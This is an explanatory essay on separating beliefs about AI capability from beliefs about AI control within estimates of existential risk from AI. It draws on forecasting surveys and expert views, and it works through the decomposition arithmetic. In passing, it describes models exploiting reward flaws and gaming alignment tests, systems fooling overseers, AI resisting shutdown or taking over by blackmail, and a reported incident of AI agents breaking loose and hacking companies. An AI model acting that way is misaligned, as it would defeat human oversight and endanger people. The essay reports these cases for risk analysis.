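# How to Separate Disagreement About AI Capability from Disagreement About AI Control

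## Why one risk number hides two beliefs

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence often summarize their view as a single number, informally called P(doom). It is the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates ranging from effectively zero, by the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Less extreme estimates also differ widely. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median was 0.12% in a skeptical group and 20% in a concerned group.

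Two people could both give a figure as low as 0.12% and still disagree about almost everything that went into it. One may doubt that anyone will build an AI powerful enough to do the damage. The other may expect such an AI within a few years but trust people to keep control of it.

So there are two beliefs to ask about. A person's capability belief is their probability that AI of a stated power will exist by a stated date. Their control belief is their probability that humans avoid losing control to such AI, given that it exists. Humans might keep control because alignment succeeds, meaning developers get an AI system to pursue the goals they or its users intend. If alignment fails, human oversight could still catch the failures, or society could respond well enough to contain them.

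### Splitting the number

These probabilities are subjective degrees of belief, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Someone who says "20%" would accept a bet at roughly four to one. A conditional probability is a degree of belief assuming something else happens. For example, a bridge may have a tiny chance of collapsing in a given year but a large chance of collapsing if there is a major earthquake.

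The two kinds of probability combine in a simple identity:

P(catastrophe) = P(capable AI) × P(catastrophe given capable AI)

Two skeptics can both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.12% for different reasons. The first thinks capable AI has a 0.2% chance of being developed, and that catastrophe would follow 60% of the time. The second thinks it has a 60% chance of being developed, and that catastrophe would follow 0.2% of the time. They agree on the overall risk but differ by a factor of 300 on each of the two probabilities behind it.

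The identity holds only if capable AI is necessary for the catastrophe. Otherwise, it needs a second term, P(no capable AI) × P(catastrophe given no capable AI), which covers cases such as a weaker system helping someone start a pandemic. Suppose the chance of capable AI is 40%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% with it and 0.1% without it. The short formula gives 2% and the full one gives 2.06%. The second term adds little here, but it could make up most of the total for someone who thinks capable AI is very unlikely.

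The last factor is also only approximately one minus the control belief. The two are equal if every loss of control ends in catastrophe and nothing else causes one. Where people set the thresholds for "loss of control" and "catastrophe" can change which belief seems to drive a disagreement.

With invented figures of 90% and 10% for "likely" and "unlikely", the four combinations of belief give these totals:

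| | Control likely to hold (10% chance of catastrophe given capable AI) | Control doubtful (90% chance of catastrophe given capable AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Capable AI likely soon (90%) | 9% | 81% |
| Capable AI unlikely soon (10%) | 1% | 9% |

Two opposite worldviews both come out at 9%.

### Who holds which pair of beliefs

Much of the public argument is about the rows of that table. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) complains that almost every AI safety discussion he encounters is about whether AI will soon start improving itself and whether to slow it down. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes how many people in AI safety circles expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years. They expect the feedback loop to quickly produce superintelligence (systems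 far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task), which will transform the world very soon after it arrives. All of this concerns capability and its effects. Someone can accept all of it, or expect superintelligence by 2030 as Patel (2026) does in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, and still belong in either column.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is in the top right. Introducing a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports his estimate of a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. His doubt about control comes from the limits of current methods. Developers can fix "reward hacks", where a model earns its training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and build better graders,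 which he expects to help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of working for superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will work out the answer during the period of fastest progress.

Christiano also puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Dividing this 50% by the 1 in 3 doesn't recover his belief about control, because the 1 in 3 covers twelve months and the 50% has no such deadline. The result would be 150%, which is impossible for a probability.

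Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are in the same corner but are more confident that control fails. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional forecast, so a reader who thought nobody would build superhuman AI for a century could still agree with it. Their urgency comes from their belief about capability. In the anniversary post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) recount a year in which AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI and then hacked other companies. Such an incident is evidence about both beliefs, since the agents had the skill to break in and their developer failed to stop them.

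A clear example of the top left is harder to find. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, is probably the closest prominent one. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, link to one of his essays as an example of AI executives predicting a century of progress within a few years. On control, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints a reply in which Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy of "showing how it's possible to build the technology responsibly" so that the rest of the industry has to follow. That strategy is a qualified bet that control is achievable. Amodei's confidence seems to depend on the pace of development, since Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, lists him among the industry leaders who think the risk of losing control is urgent enough to justify slowing development soon.

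The best reason for optimism about control is how existing AI systems behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), judged most current large language models to be "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. Researchers disagree about how far good behavior today predicts good behavior from much stronger systems. The question came up again in November 2026, when Patel hosted a debate between the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) names as one crux how well AIs that far outnumber and outthink humans would treat people, and how much people can infer about that from the apparent niceness of current AIs.

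Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan come nearest to the bottom left, where capable AI is not imminent and control holds. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the view that it is something like a separate species. Their strongest argument is that bottlenecks leave time to build defenses. A drug designed by AI still has to go through clinical trials, and organizations change slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan, now writing with Rishi Bommasani, also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

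The fit is imperfect, because Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They belong in the bottom row only if "capable" means able to remake or overpower society, rather than able to score well on tests. They also give no probability that control holds, and instead propose a plan in which alignment is one defense among many and society's resilience matters more than it does now.

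The remaining position is to think capable AI is some way off and doubt that anyone could control it. Few people argue for this pair of beliefs in public, perhaps because they see little reason to write about a distant danger. Erdil holds the first belief. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 (Kokotajlo gives more than 50%), and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. There is little evidence that he holds the second belief. He agreed with Kokotajlo that civilization needs a real plan, but that falls well short of predicting that control will fail.

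Someone who combines Erdil's dates with Hubinger's worry would report a modest risk by 2029 and a large one by 2100. This position is still coherent, because a later arrival date helps solve alignment only if people use the extra years to work on it.

Part of the reason the two beliefs are so easy to confuse is that they tend to travel together. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of these, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" and 35% agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. The first statement is mostly about capability and the second about control. On a five-point scale of agreement, the groups averaged as follows:

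| Statement | Academics | Safety researchers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 1.86 | 1.32 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 2.93 | 1.29 | 1.64 |

Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship program, and just 10% of the people Field emailed replied, so I wouldn't rely on the exact gaps. But the gaps suggest that when a typical academic and a typical safety researcher argue about P(doom), they disagree about both AI capability and AI control.

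### Agreeing today for different reasons

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, used claims about both capability and control to assess whether misalignment in the company's models could lead to catastrophe. On capability, Anthropic argued that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. On control, it argued that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knows about.

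METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then reviewed the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its own conclusions.

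Two readers could both put the risk from a current model at 1% (the numbers are made up). The first follows METR's reasoning and sees a 2% chance that the model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that it would cause one if capable. The second credits the safeguards and sees a 50% chance that the model is capable enough, but only a 2% chance of catastrophe if so. Then a stronger model comes out, and both readers agree that it is 90% likely to be capable enough. If neither has changed their mind about control, the first reader's estimate rises to 45% and the second's to 1.8%, a gap that nobody could have predicted from the shared 1% alone.

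The capability half of the case shows signs of weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from early November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure, which is a problem for anyone whose reassurance depends on knowing the limits of those capabilities.

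Control is no easier to measure than capability. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for testing whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control, and that when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training just taught it to game the test. So when people can no longer take reassurance from AI's limited capability, they will rely on beliefs about control that rest heavily on judgment.

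### What each belief means for policy

Of the two people in the table who both say 9%, one thinks capable AI is 90% likely and would have a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The other has those figures reversed. If an alignment research program lowered the chance of catastrophe given capable AI by five percentage points, total risk would fall by 4.5 points on the first person's estimates and by half a point on the second's. If a slowdown instead made capable AI five points less likely by the same date, total risk would fall by half a point on the first person's estimates and by 4.5 points on the second's, though taking five points off a 10% chance is presumably harder than taking them off 90%.

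They should also differ about preparing for capable AI to arrive without a catastrophe. The first person gives that outcome an 81% chance and the second gives it 1%, so disrupted labor markets and outdated institutions are close to the first person's central forecast but not the second's.

Policies rarely affect only one factor. A slowdown delays capable AI and also gives alignment researchers more time. Christiano's proposal is largely meant to provide that time. He wants developers to pause algorithmic progress until their security and alignment work are ready for what comes next. Someone who thought control was already in good shape would see much less point in the delay, even if they shared his timeline.

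Beliefs about control also shape how people judge the AI companies. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great to someone who believes the safety problems are difficult but solvable with its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. Differences over timing can matter less than expected. Kokotajlo and Erdil differ by more than 30 percentage points on the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Patel had expected a debate, but found that they agreed either probability is high enough to need a serious plan.

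## Defining capability, control and catastrophe

Multiplying a belief about capability by a belief about control only works if both are about the same kind of AI. "Capable" could mean good enough to do most office work, or strong enough to overpower every government. Someone can think AI will almost certainly reach the first level this century but is very unlikely to reach the second. So the threshold chosen for "capable" affects how much of a disagreement appears to be about capability and how much about control.

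The clearest example comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the 2023 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues that produced the medians of 0.12% and 20%. The study included 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters (generalists with top records on short-run forecasting questions), and 11 researchers concerned about AI. One participant suggested adding a survey on long-run outcomes, and the answers located the same disagreement in two different places.

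### One study, two thresholds

The survey defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95% of "economically relevant domains". A panel of US economists would judge whether it had arrived. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance of existing by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

Dividing each group's risk estimate by these figures gives the chance of catastrophe if powerful AI exists. It is about 0.13% for the skeptics (0.12% / 90%) and 23% for the concerned group (20% / 88%). These results are rough, because the calculation mixes medians from different questions and assumes that only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe. But the groups nearly agree on capability, while their estimates of the chance of catastrophe given powerful AI differ by a factor of about 170, so this looks like a dispute about control.

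Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when, if ever, AI will have displaced humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". Displacement would require a balance of power between AI and humans at least as lopsided as the one between humans and other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never", which suggests they think displacement is less than 50% likely ever to happen.

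The skeptics thought displacement would take centuries, even if powerful AI is 90% likely by 2100, partly because they expected a long tail of important tasks to still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also thought AI's physical abilities would lag behind its cognitive ones, and that an AI would need both kinds to gain power over physical resources. Some expected AI to run short of useful training data. They also expected slow adoption. One skeptic, whom the study calls Ash, pointed out that anything an AI invents, including a lethal technology, would also take time to deploy.

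The concerned group replied that an AI wouldn't need robots if it could bribe or blackmail people, or do what it wanted through computer systems. They also expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, so that the step from powerful AI to AI far beyond humans would be short. The two groups' disagreement about timing is therefore mainly about how long that step would take.

There is a smaller disagreement about deployment. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100 but not be in wide use, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Subtracting these from the earlier figures leaves roughly 70% and 84% for powerful AI in wide use. The survey's wording included both coordinated human decisions and prohibitive costs as reasons AI might not be widely used. Deciding to hold AI back is a way of keeping control, but a system too expensive to run is arguably not very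 capable, so the 20.4% can't be attributed wholly to beliefs about capability or to beliefs about control.

Now suppose the threshold is AI that could overpower humanity, and that a skeptic gives it a 3% chance by 2100 while a concerned participant gives it 75% (both numbers are invented). Their totals of 0.12% and 20% then imply a 4% and a 27% chance of catastrophe given such AI. They now differ by a factor of 25 on capability and less than 7 on the chance of catastrophe given that capability, although neither has changed their mind.

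The displacement question mixes the two beliefs, so it is a poor choice for this higher threshold. Someone who expects vastly superhuman AI under permanent human control should answer "never", and so should someone who expects no such AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post announcing the study also objected that people might choose to defer to AI advisers that really do represent their interests. The institute agreed that the question was "highly imperfect". The commenter suggested asking when AIs will exceed present-day humans by as much as humans exceed field mice, assuming that all the AIs worked together and ignoring any deliberate checks on their power. That version is about capability alone, though it is unclear who would judge it.

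The study's question about economic growth has a similar flaw. Participants estimated the chance that, in some year before 2070, world output would be more than 15% above its previous peak. The median was 43% in the concerned group and 2% in the skeptical group, and the groups' ranges did not overlap. The question mixes capability with control because its rules exclude anything produced by AI outside human control. A person could give a low number because they doubt that AI will be so productive, or because they doubt that people will be in charge of it.

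### Thresholds in other surveys

Other forecasters have used quite different thresholds for capability. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and asked about human-level performance in two ways. High-level machine intelligence means unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor means machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

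An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so a gap of about 70 years is surprising. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for it. The second question left out the first's instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and it alone came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Respondents also may not have thought of physical work until they read "occupations", or may have answered about adoption despite instructions to consider only feasibility. Two people could appear to disagree by decades about capability just because they had answered different versions of the question.

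The same abbreviation can refer to different thresholds. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, HLMI stands for human-level machine intelligence, which requires AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task, but not at physical work. The median forecast was 2030. The definition explains only part of the difference from 2047, because the respondents were also different.

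The long tail the skeptics described also appears in older forecasts by AI researchers. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave even odds that within 25 years AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and that within 50 years it could automate 99%.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who breaks AI risk into a chain of premises, bases his threshold on the kind of AI system. His "APS" systems have advanced capabilities, plan, and are strategically aware.

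| Threshold | What AI must be able to do | Does physical work count? |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains | No |
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| Full automation of labor (Grace and colleagues) | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
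| Human-level machine intelligence (AI Futures Project) | Beat humans at every cognitive task | No |
| Transformative AI (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Automate 90% or 99% of the tasks people are paid to do | Yes |
| APS systems (Carlsmith) | Outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would achieve | Not necessarily |

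Carlsmith's definition changes how we classify the opinion, held by some of the skeptics, that AI will remain a tool with no goals of its own. Under his threshold, this is a belief about capability, because people who hold it doubt that the relevant AI will exist. Under the 95% threshold, the same opinion is a belief about control, because they accept that the AI will exist and expect it to be safe.

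### What counts as a catastrophe

The outcome needs a threshold too. In the 2023 study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" that begins before 2100. A collapse had to keep world output below $1 trillion a year, or the human population below 1 million, for at least a million years. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about both narrower and broader outcomes, and the gap between the groups varied enormously:

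| Outcome caused by AI | Skeptical median | Concerned median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 0.02% | 12% | 800 (before rounding) |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| Over 60% of humanity dies within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Any of six bad outcomes before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Any of six bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

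In three of the six bad outcomes, humanity goes extinct, through human misuse of AI, an AI's own intent, or an accident. The fourth is the loss of more than half the population. In the other two, people survive but typical well-being falls below 4 on a 10-point scale, either because people misuse AI or because of misalignment and accidents.

The two groups nearly agree over 1,000 years mostly because the deadline is longer. The concerned group put 35% on a bad outcome before 2100, 3% on the following century and 1% on the years from 2200 to 3023. The skeptics put 7.6%, 12% and 20% on the same periods. (The skeptics' figures add up to about 40%. The 30% comes from a separate question, on which the median skeptic gave a 70% chance of avoiding all six outcomes, and medians of separate questions need not be consistent.) A skeptic's low number for 2100 may therefore partly reflect a belief that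 the dangerous systems will come later.

The broader list also includes harms that have little to do with losing control. The skeptics' medians for the six outcomes before 2100 add up to about 7.6%, and 4 points of that come from people deliberately using AI to cause great harm, for example by creating a global surveillance state. The AI could be doing exactly what its users want in that case. The concerned group gave this outcome only 2%. So some of the agreement comes from adding a danger that the skeptics consider more likely than the concerned group does, and that the control belief doesn't cover.

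The opposite complaint is that the main definition is too narrow. The forum commenter shared much of the concerned group's outlook but thought the study's definition covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes they expected from an AI takeover. In one of their scenarios, AIs seize power violently, kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, and leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources, but the economy grows rapidly and the population never drops below 1 million. In another, AIs gain legal rights and acquire most of the world's wealth through their labor without killing anyone. The commenter granted that people may disagree about how bad the second scenario is.

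The Forecasting Research Institute replied that it had wanted the definition to include an unrecoverable dystopia, but couldn't find satisfactory rules for deciding whether one had occurred. Its concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. The Institute also noted that a large gap remained on the question about 60% of humanity dying. That gap addresses the worry about literal extinction, but not the one about takeovers in which most people survive.

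The objection applied to at least one participant. A member of the concerned group lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that don't immediately cause extinction, and tentatively put 10% on a takeover without extinction. Their expectation that AI would take over had hardly changed, but anyone who treated the forecast as a measure of control would have thought the participant had become more optimistic.

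Other surveys define catastrophe differently. In one question, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about the probability of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for an audience at Harvard. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, sets the threshold at the death of more than 10% of the world's population. A permanent takeover that killed no one would meet only the first definition, while a pandemic that killed a billion people would meet only the second.

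### The parts of control

Because humans can lose control without a catastrophe following, it helps to add a third factor:

P(catastrophe) = P(capable AI) × P(loss of control given capable AI) × P(catastrophe given loss of control)

The control belief is one minus the middle factor. It has three parts, and people can be optimistic about one and pessimistic about another.

The first part is technical alignment. The skeptics in the study argued that an AI could have a vast range of goals, few of which would benefit from killing everyone, and that systems trained on human data would probably pick up human values. The concerned group thought that many different goals would give an AI reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, a tendency called instrumental convergence. They also worried that an AI could learn a goal that looks safe in training but is dangerous in other settings.

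Oversight matters if alignment fails. Some skeptics expected testers to catch a deceptive system before it became dangerous, or other AIs to help find misaligned ones. Stella, a concerned participant, doubted that such safeguards address the core problem. She argued that someone will eventually build an AI with a badly specified, open-ended goal, and that a safe system can help only if it can stop the unsafe one. A system that is safe because its developers limited its capabilities probably couldn't do that.

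Society's response includes regulation, decisions not to deploy a system, and efforts to shut one down. Skeptics expected governments to act as AI began to cause harm, and noted that greater public worry makes a serious response more likely. The concerned group pointed to the weak record of global efforts on nuclear weapons and climate change, and added that regulation usually follows an incident, when it may be too late.

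In a recorded call, Blake, a skeptic, and Wesley, from the concerned group, were surprisingly close on the technical questions. Wesley attributed 95% of their risk estimate to two unsolved problems: supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and preventing systems from faking good behavior. Blake thought current safeguards looked insufficient and didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time. Yet Blake put existential risk at only about one in a thousand, in part because Blake gave more weight to politics, regulation and the complexity of the world. Asking them only whether AI will be "under control" would not have shown that they differed less on the technical problems than on these other factors.

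These defenses shouldn't be treated as independent, so the probability that each one fails has to assume that the earlier ones have already failed. Suppose alignment fails with 50% probability, oversight with 20%, and society's response with 10%. If these failures were independent, the chance of losing control would be 1%. But an AI that can fool its overseers can probably fool regulators as well. If oversight fails 60% of the time when alignment has failed, and society's response fails 50% of the time when both have failed, the chance is 15%.

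How hard it would be to physically kill everyone is a separate question. Skeptics stressed that humans are spread out and resilient. One cited Iqaluit, a Canadian city reachable only by air or sea. Another noted that about 75% of Papua New Guinea's people live in rural areas at subsistence level, so if they alone survived, more than 7 million humans would remain. That is well above the study's 1 million cutoff. The concerned group answered that a superintelligent AI could first reshape the world so that few people lived out of reach, and could devise methods that humans can't imagine.

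This argument fits best in the third factor, because it doesn't fit neatly under either belief. Humans could have lost control even if seven million people survived in Papua New Guinea, so someone who relies on this argument could expect AI to take over and still report a tiny risk of existential catastrophe. Whether an AI could reach those survivors does depend on its power, but a capability threshold of "able to kill everyone" would exclude many systems that could take over.

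Dividing the study's existential risk medians by its medians for 60% of humanity dying gives 12% for the skeptics and 63% for the concerned group. So, roughly, disagreement about whether such a disaster would become existential accounts for a factor of 5 in the 167-fold gap in existential risk, and disagreement about whether it would happen at all accounts for a factor of 32. After hearing that Blake gave a 1.5% chance of 60% of humanity dying, Wesley similarly thought that most of their disagreement was not about how hard humans are to kill.

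### A checklist for writing the two questions

- Describe the AI by what it can do, and set the threshold at the least capable system that could plausibly cause the catastrophe. If people disagree about where that is, ask at two thresholds, such as 95% of cognitive work and the ability to overpower every government.
- State whether physical work counts, whether the AI must pursue goals of its own, and whether it must be in wide use or merely feasible.
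- Keep any mention of who is in charge out of the capability question.
- Give a deadline and say who will judge whether the AI exists.
- Begin the control question with "Suppose AI of this description exists by" the same deadline, so that people who doubt it will exist still have to answer. METR (2025) did something similar when it asked 18 forecasters to suppose that AI matches top human researchers at AI research tasks by 2027, and then to estimate the chance that AI progress would more than triple in speed.
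- Say how long after the AI arrives humans have to keep control.
- Count a takeover as a loss of control even if most people survive. Exclude cases where people misuse an obedient AI, and decide in advance whether freely deferring to AI advisers counts.
- Ask separately how likely a loss of control is to end in catastrophe, and use the same definition of catastrophe in the overall risk question.
- Give everyone the same answer format. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would reach a 50% chance, the answers put it 17 years away. When they asked other respondents for the probability by fixed years, the 50% point was 34 years away.
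- Ask for the overall risk as well, and compare it with the product of the parts plus any risk from less capable AI. If the two are far apart, ask the person which number they would change.

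## Calculating how much of the gap each belief explains

Once two people have answered the same two questions, some arithmetic shows how much of the gap between their totals comes from each belief. Take an invented pair, Ann and Ben:

| | Chance of capable AI by 2100 | Chance of catastrophe given capable AI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Ben | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |

Conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe given capable AI, stands in for the control belief because multiplying it by the capability belief gives the total risk.

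### Comparing ratios

Ann's total is 24 times Ben's. Her capability belief is 3 times his and her conditional risk is 8 times his, and 3 × 8 = 24. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition:

ln 3 + ln 8 = ln 24, or 1.10 + 2.08 = 3.18

Capability therefore explains 1.10 / 3.18 of the gap, or about 35%, and control explains the other 65%. These shares are the same whether the calculation starts from Ann or from Ben. Capability's share also stays the same if they later split the conditional risk into smaller steps, such as losing control and then failing to recover.

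### Swapping one belief at a time

The other approach works in percentage points. Replacing Ben's capability belief with Ann's raises his total from 1.5% to 4.5%. Then replacing his conditional risk with hers raises it to 36%. This approach therefore attributes 3 points of the 34.5-point gap to capability and 31.5 to control.

The split changes if we start with control instead. If Ben adopts Ann's conditional risk but keeps his own capability belief, his total rises to 12%, so control explains 10.5 points of the gap and capability explains the remaining 24. Capability explains 70% of the gap in this order, compared with 9% when capability changes first.

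Banks have the same problem when they want to know which part of a model caused a wrong forecast of loan losses. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) illustrates it with a model that predicts sales of 16 units at $2 each, when actual sales are 10 units at $1. Price accounts for $16 of the $22 error if it is corrected first, but only $10 if it is corrected after volume.

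The problem comes from an interaction term, the part of the gap that exists only because both factors differ. If Ben changes only his capability belief, his total rises by 3 points, and if he changes only his conditional risk, it rises by 10.5. The other 21 points appear only when he changes both, and swapping the beliefs one at a time attributes all 21 to whichever he changes second.

There is no theoretical reason to prefer one order, as *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) points out, so a popular solution is to average over all of them. The result is the Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 method for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For Ann and Ben, it gives capability 13.5 points (39%) and control 21 points (61%). With two beliefs there is a shortcut, which is to multiply the difference in one belief by the average of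 the other:

- Capability: (0.9 − 0.3) × 0.225 = 0.135
- Control: (0.4 − 0.05) × 0.6 = 0.21

Averaging the two orders throws away information. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) makes the same criticism of a similar method for explaining differences between groups. Here, each order measures the effect of a different change. Ben would move by 3 points if he adopted Ann's view of capability and changed nothing else, while Ann would drop by 24 if she adopted his. So evidence about capability should affect her total far more than his, which the 39% doesn't show. Both orders are worth reporting alongside the average.

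The Shapley value also depends on how finely people divide the risk. Suppose Ann's 40% is a 50% chance of losing control times an 80% chance that this ends in catastrophe, while Ben's 5% is 25% times 20%. Treating capability and these two control steps as three separate factors lowers capability's share from 39% to 35%, though nobody has changed their mind. One remedy is to swap related factors together as a group, as Mei and Lin (2026) describe for bank forecasts in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*. Grouping the two control steps returns capability's share to 39%.

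### Which scale to use

The two methods often come out close, as they do for Ann and Ben. In the sales example, they differ by about 11 cents.

The log method suits small risks because it registers differences that barely show up in percentage points. It treats a move from 0.01% to 0.1% as equal to a move from 1% to 10%. But this makes it sensitive to how people write down tiny numbers. In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the lowest final forecast among the skeptics was 0.0001%. If that person had written 0.01% instead, the log gap between them and someone at 20% would have shrunk by more than a third, while the gap in percentage points would have barely changed.

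The log method doesn't work for a forecast of zero, because zero has no logarithm. Mei and Lin replace zeros with a tiny positive number, and suggest trying several to see how much the choice matters. High risks cause a different problem, because forecasts of 99% and 50% differ by less than a factor of 2, while the chances of avoiding catastrophe they imply, 1% and 50%, differ by a factor of 50.

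Percentage points are better than a log scale for making decisions. A policy that cuts total risk by 2 points has the same expected benefit whether the risk started at 3% or 30%, but on a log scale the cut from 3% looks far larger.

### The 2023 study's medians

The same methods work on the 2023 study's medians. The skeptics' medians were 90% for powerful AI by 2100 and 0.12% for existential catastrophe, and the concerned group's were 88% and 20%. These imply that the risk of catastrophe given powerful AI was about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group.

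At this threshold, virtually the whole gap comes from disagreement about what would happen once powerful AI exists. On the log scale, capability explains −0.4% of the gap and the conditional belief explains 100.4%. In percentage points, the Shapley shares are −1% and 101%. Capability's share is negative because the skeptics were slightly more confident than the concerned group that powerful AI would arrive. If the skeptics had also given 88%, as the concerned group did, the gap would have been a little wider.

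I wouldn't read much into the decimals, because the product of two medians generally isn't the median of the products. Suppose three people have capability beliefs of 90%, 50% and 10%, and conditional risks of 10%, 50% and 90%, respectively. Their totals are 9%, 25% and 9%. Dividing the median total (9%) by the median capability belief (50%) gives a conditional risk of 18%, when the true median is 50%. A better method is to do the calculation for each of the study's 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, then look at the spread of results.

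The shares could vary widely from pair to pair. Final risk estimates ran from 0.0001% to 2% among the skeptics and from 2.4% to 55% in the concerned group, so the closest pair, at 2% and 2.4%, nearly agreed. If their capability beliefs were 75% and 90% (invented numbers), both would have a conditional risk of about 2.7%, and the difference in their capability beliefs would explain the entire gap. When two final estimates are this close, a small change in either belief can change the shares greatly.

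The sample is another reason for caution, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed. The skeptics had all put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament, and the organizers picked concerned participants whom they expected to put existential risk above 10%. The earlier tournament didn't select for disagreement in this way. Its median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and its median superforecaster gave 0.38%, a factor of 8, compared with 167 for existential catastrophe in the follow-up. Extinction is a narrower outcome, so the two ratios aren't strictly comparable, but the 167 shouldn't be taken as the typical gap between experts and forecasters.

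The largest caveat is that the result depends on how strictly capable AI is defined. The table below makes the definition stricter while keeping the two totals at 0.12% and 20%. The capability figures in the first row come from the study, and those in the other rows are hypothetical.

| Threshold for capable AI | Skeptic's capability belief | Concerned participant's capability belief | Capability's share (log) | Capability's share (points) |
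|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 95% of cognitive work (study medians) | 90% | 88% | −0.4% | −1% |
| Better than people at all work, including physical work (hypothetical) | 30% | 80% | 19% | 32% |
| Able to overpower humanity (hypothetical) | 3% | 75% | 63% | 56% |

The skeptics expected a long delay after powerful AI arrives, so the real numbers would probably move in this direction, but the study doesn't show how far.

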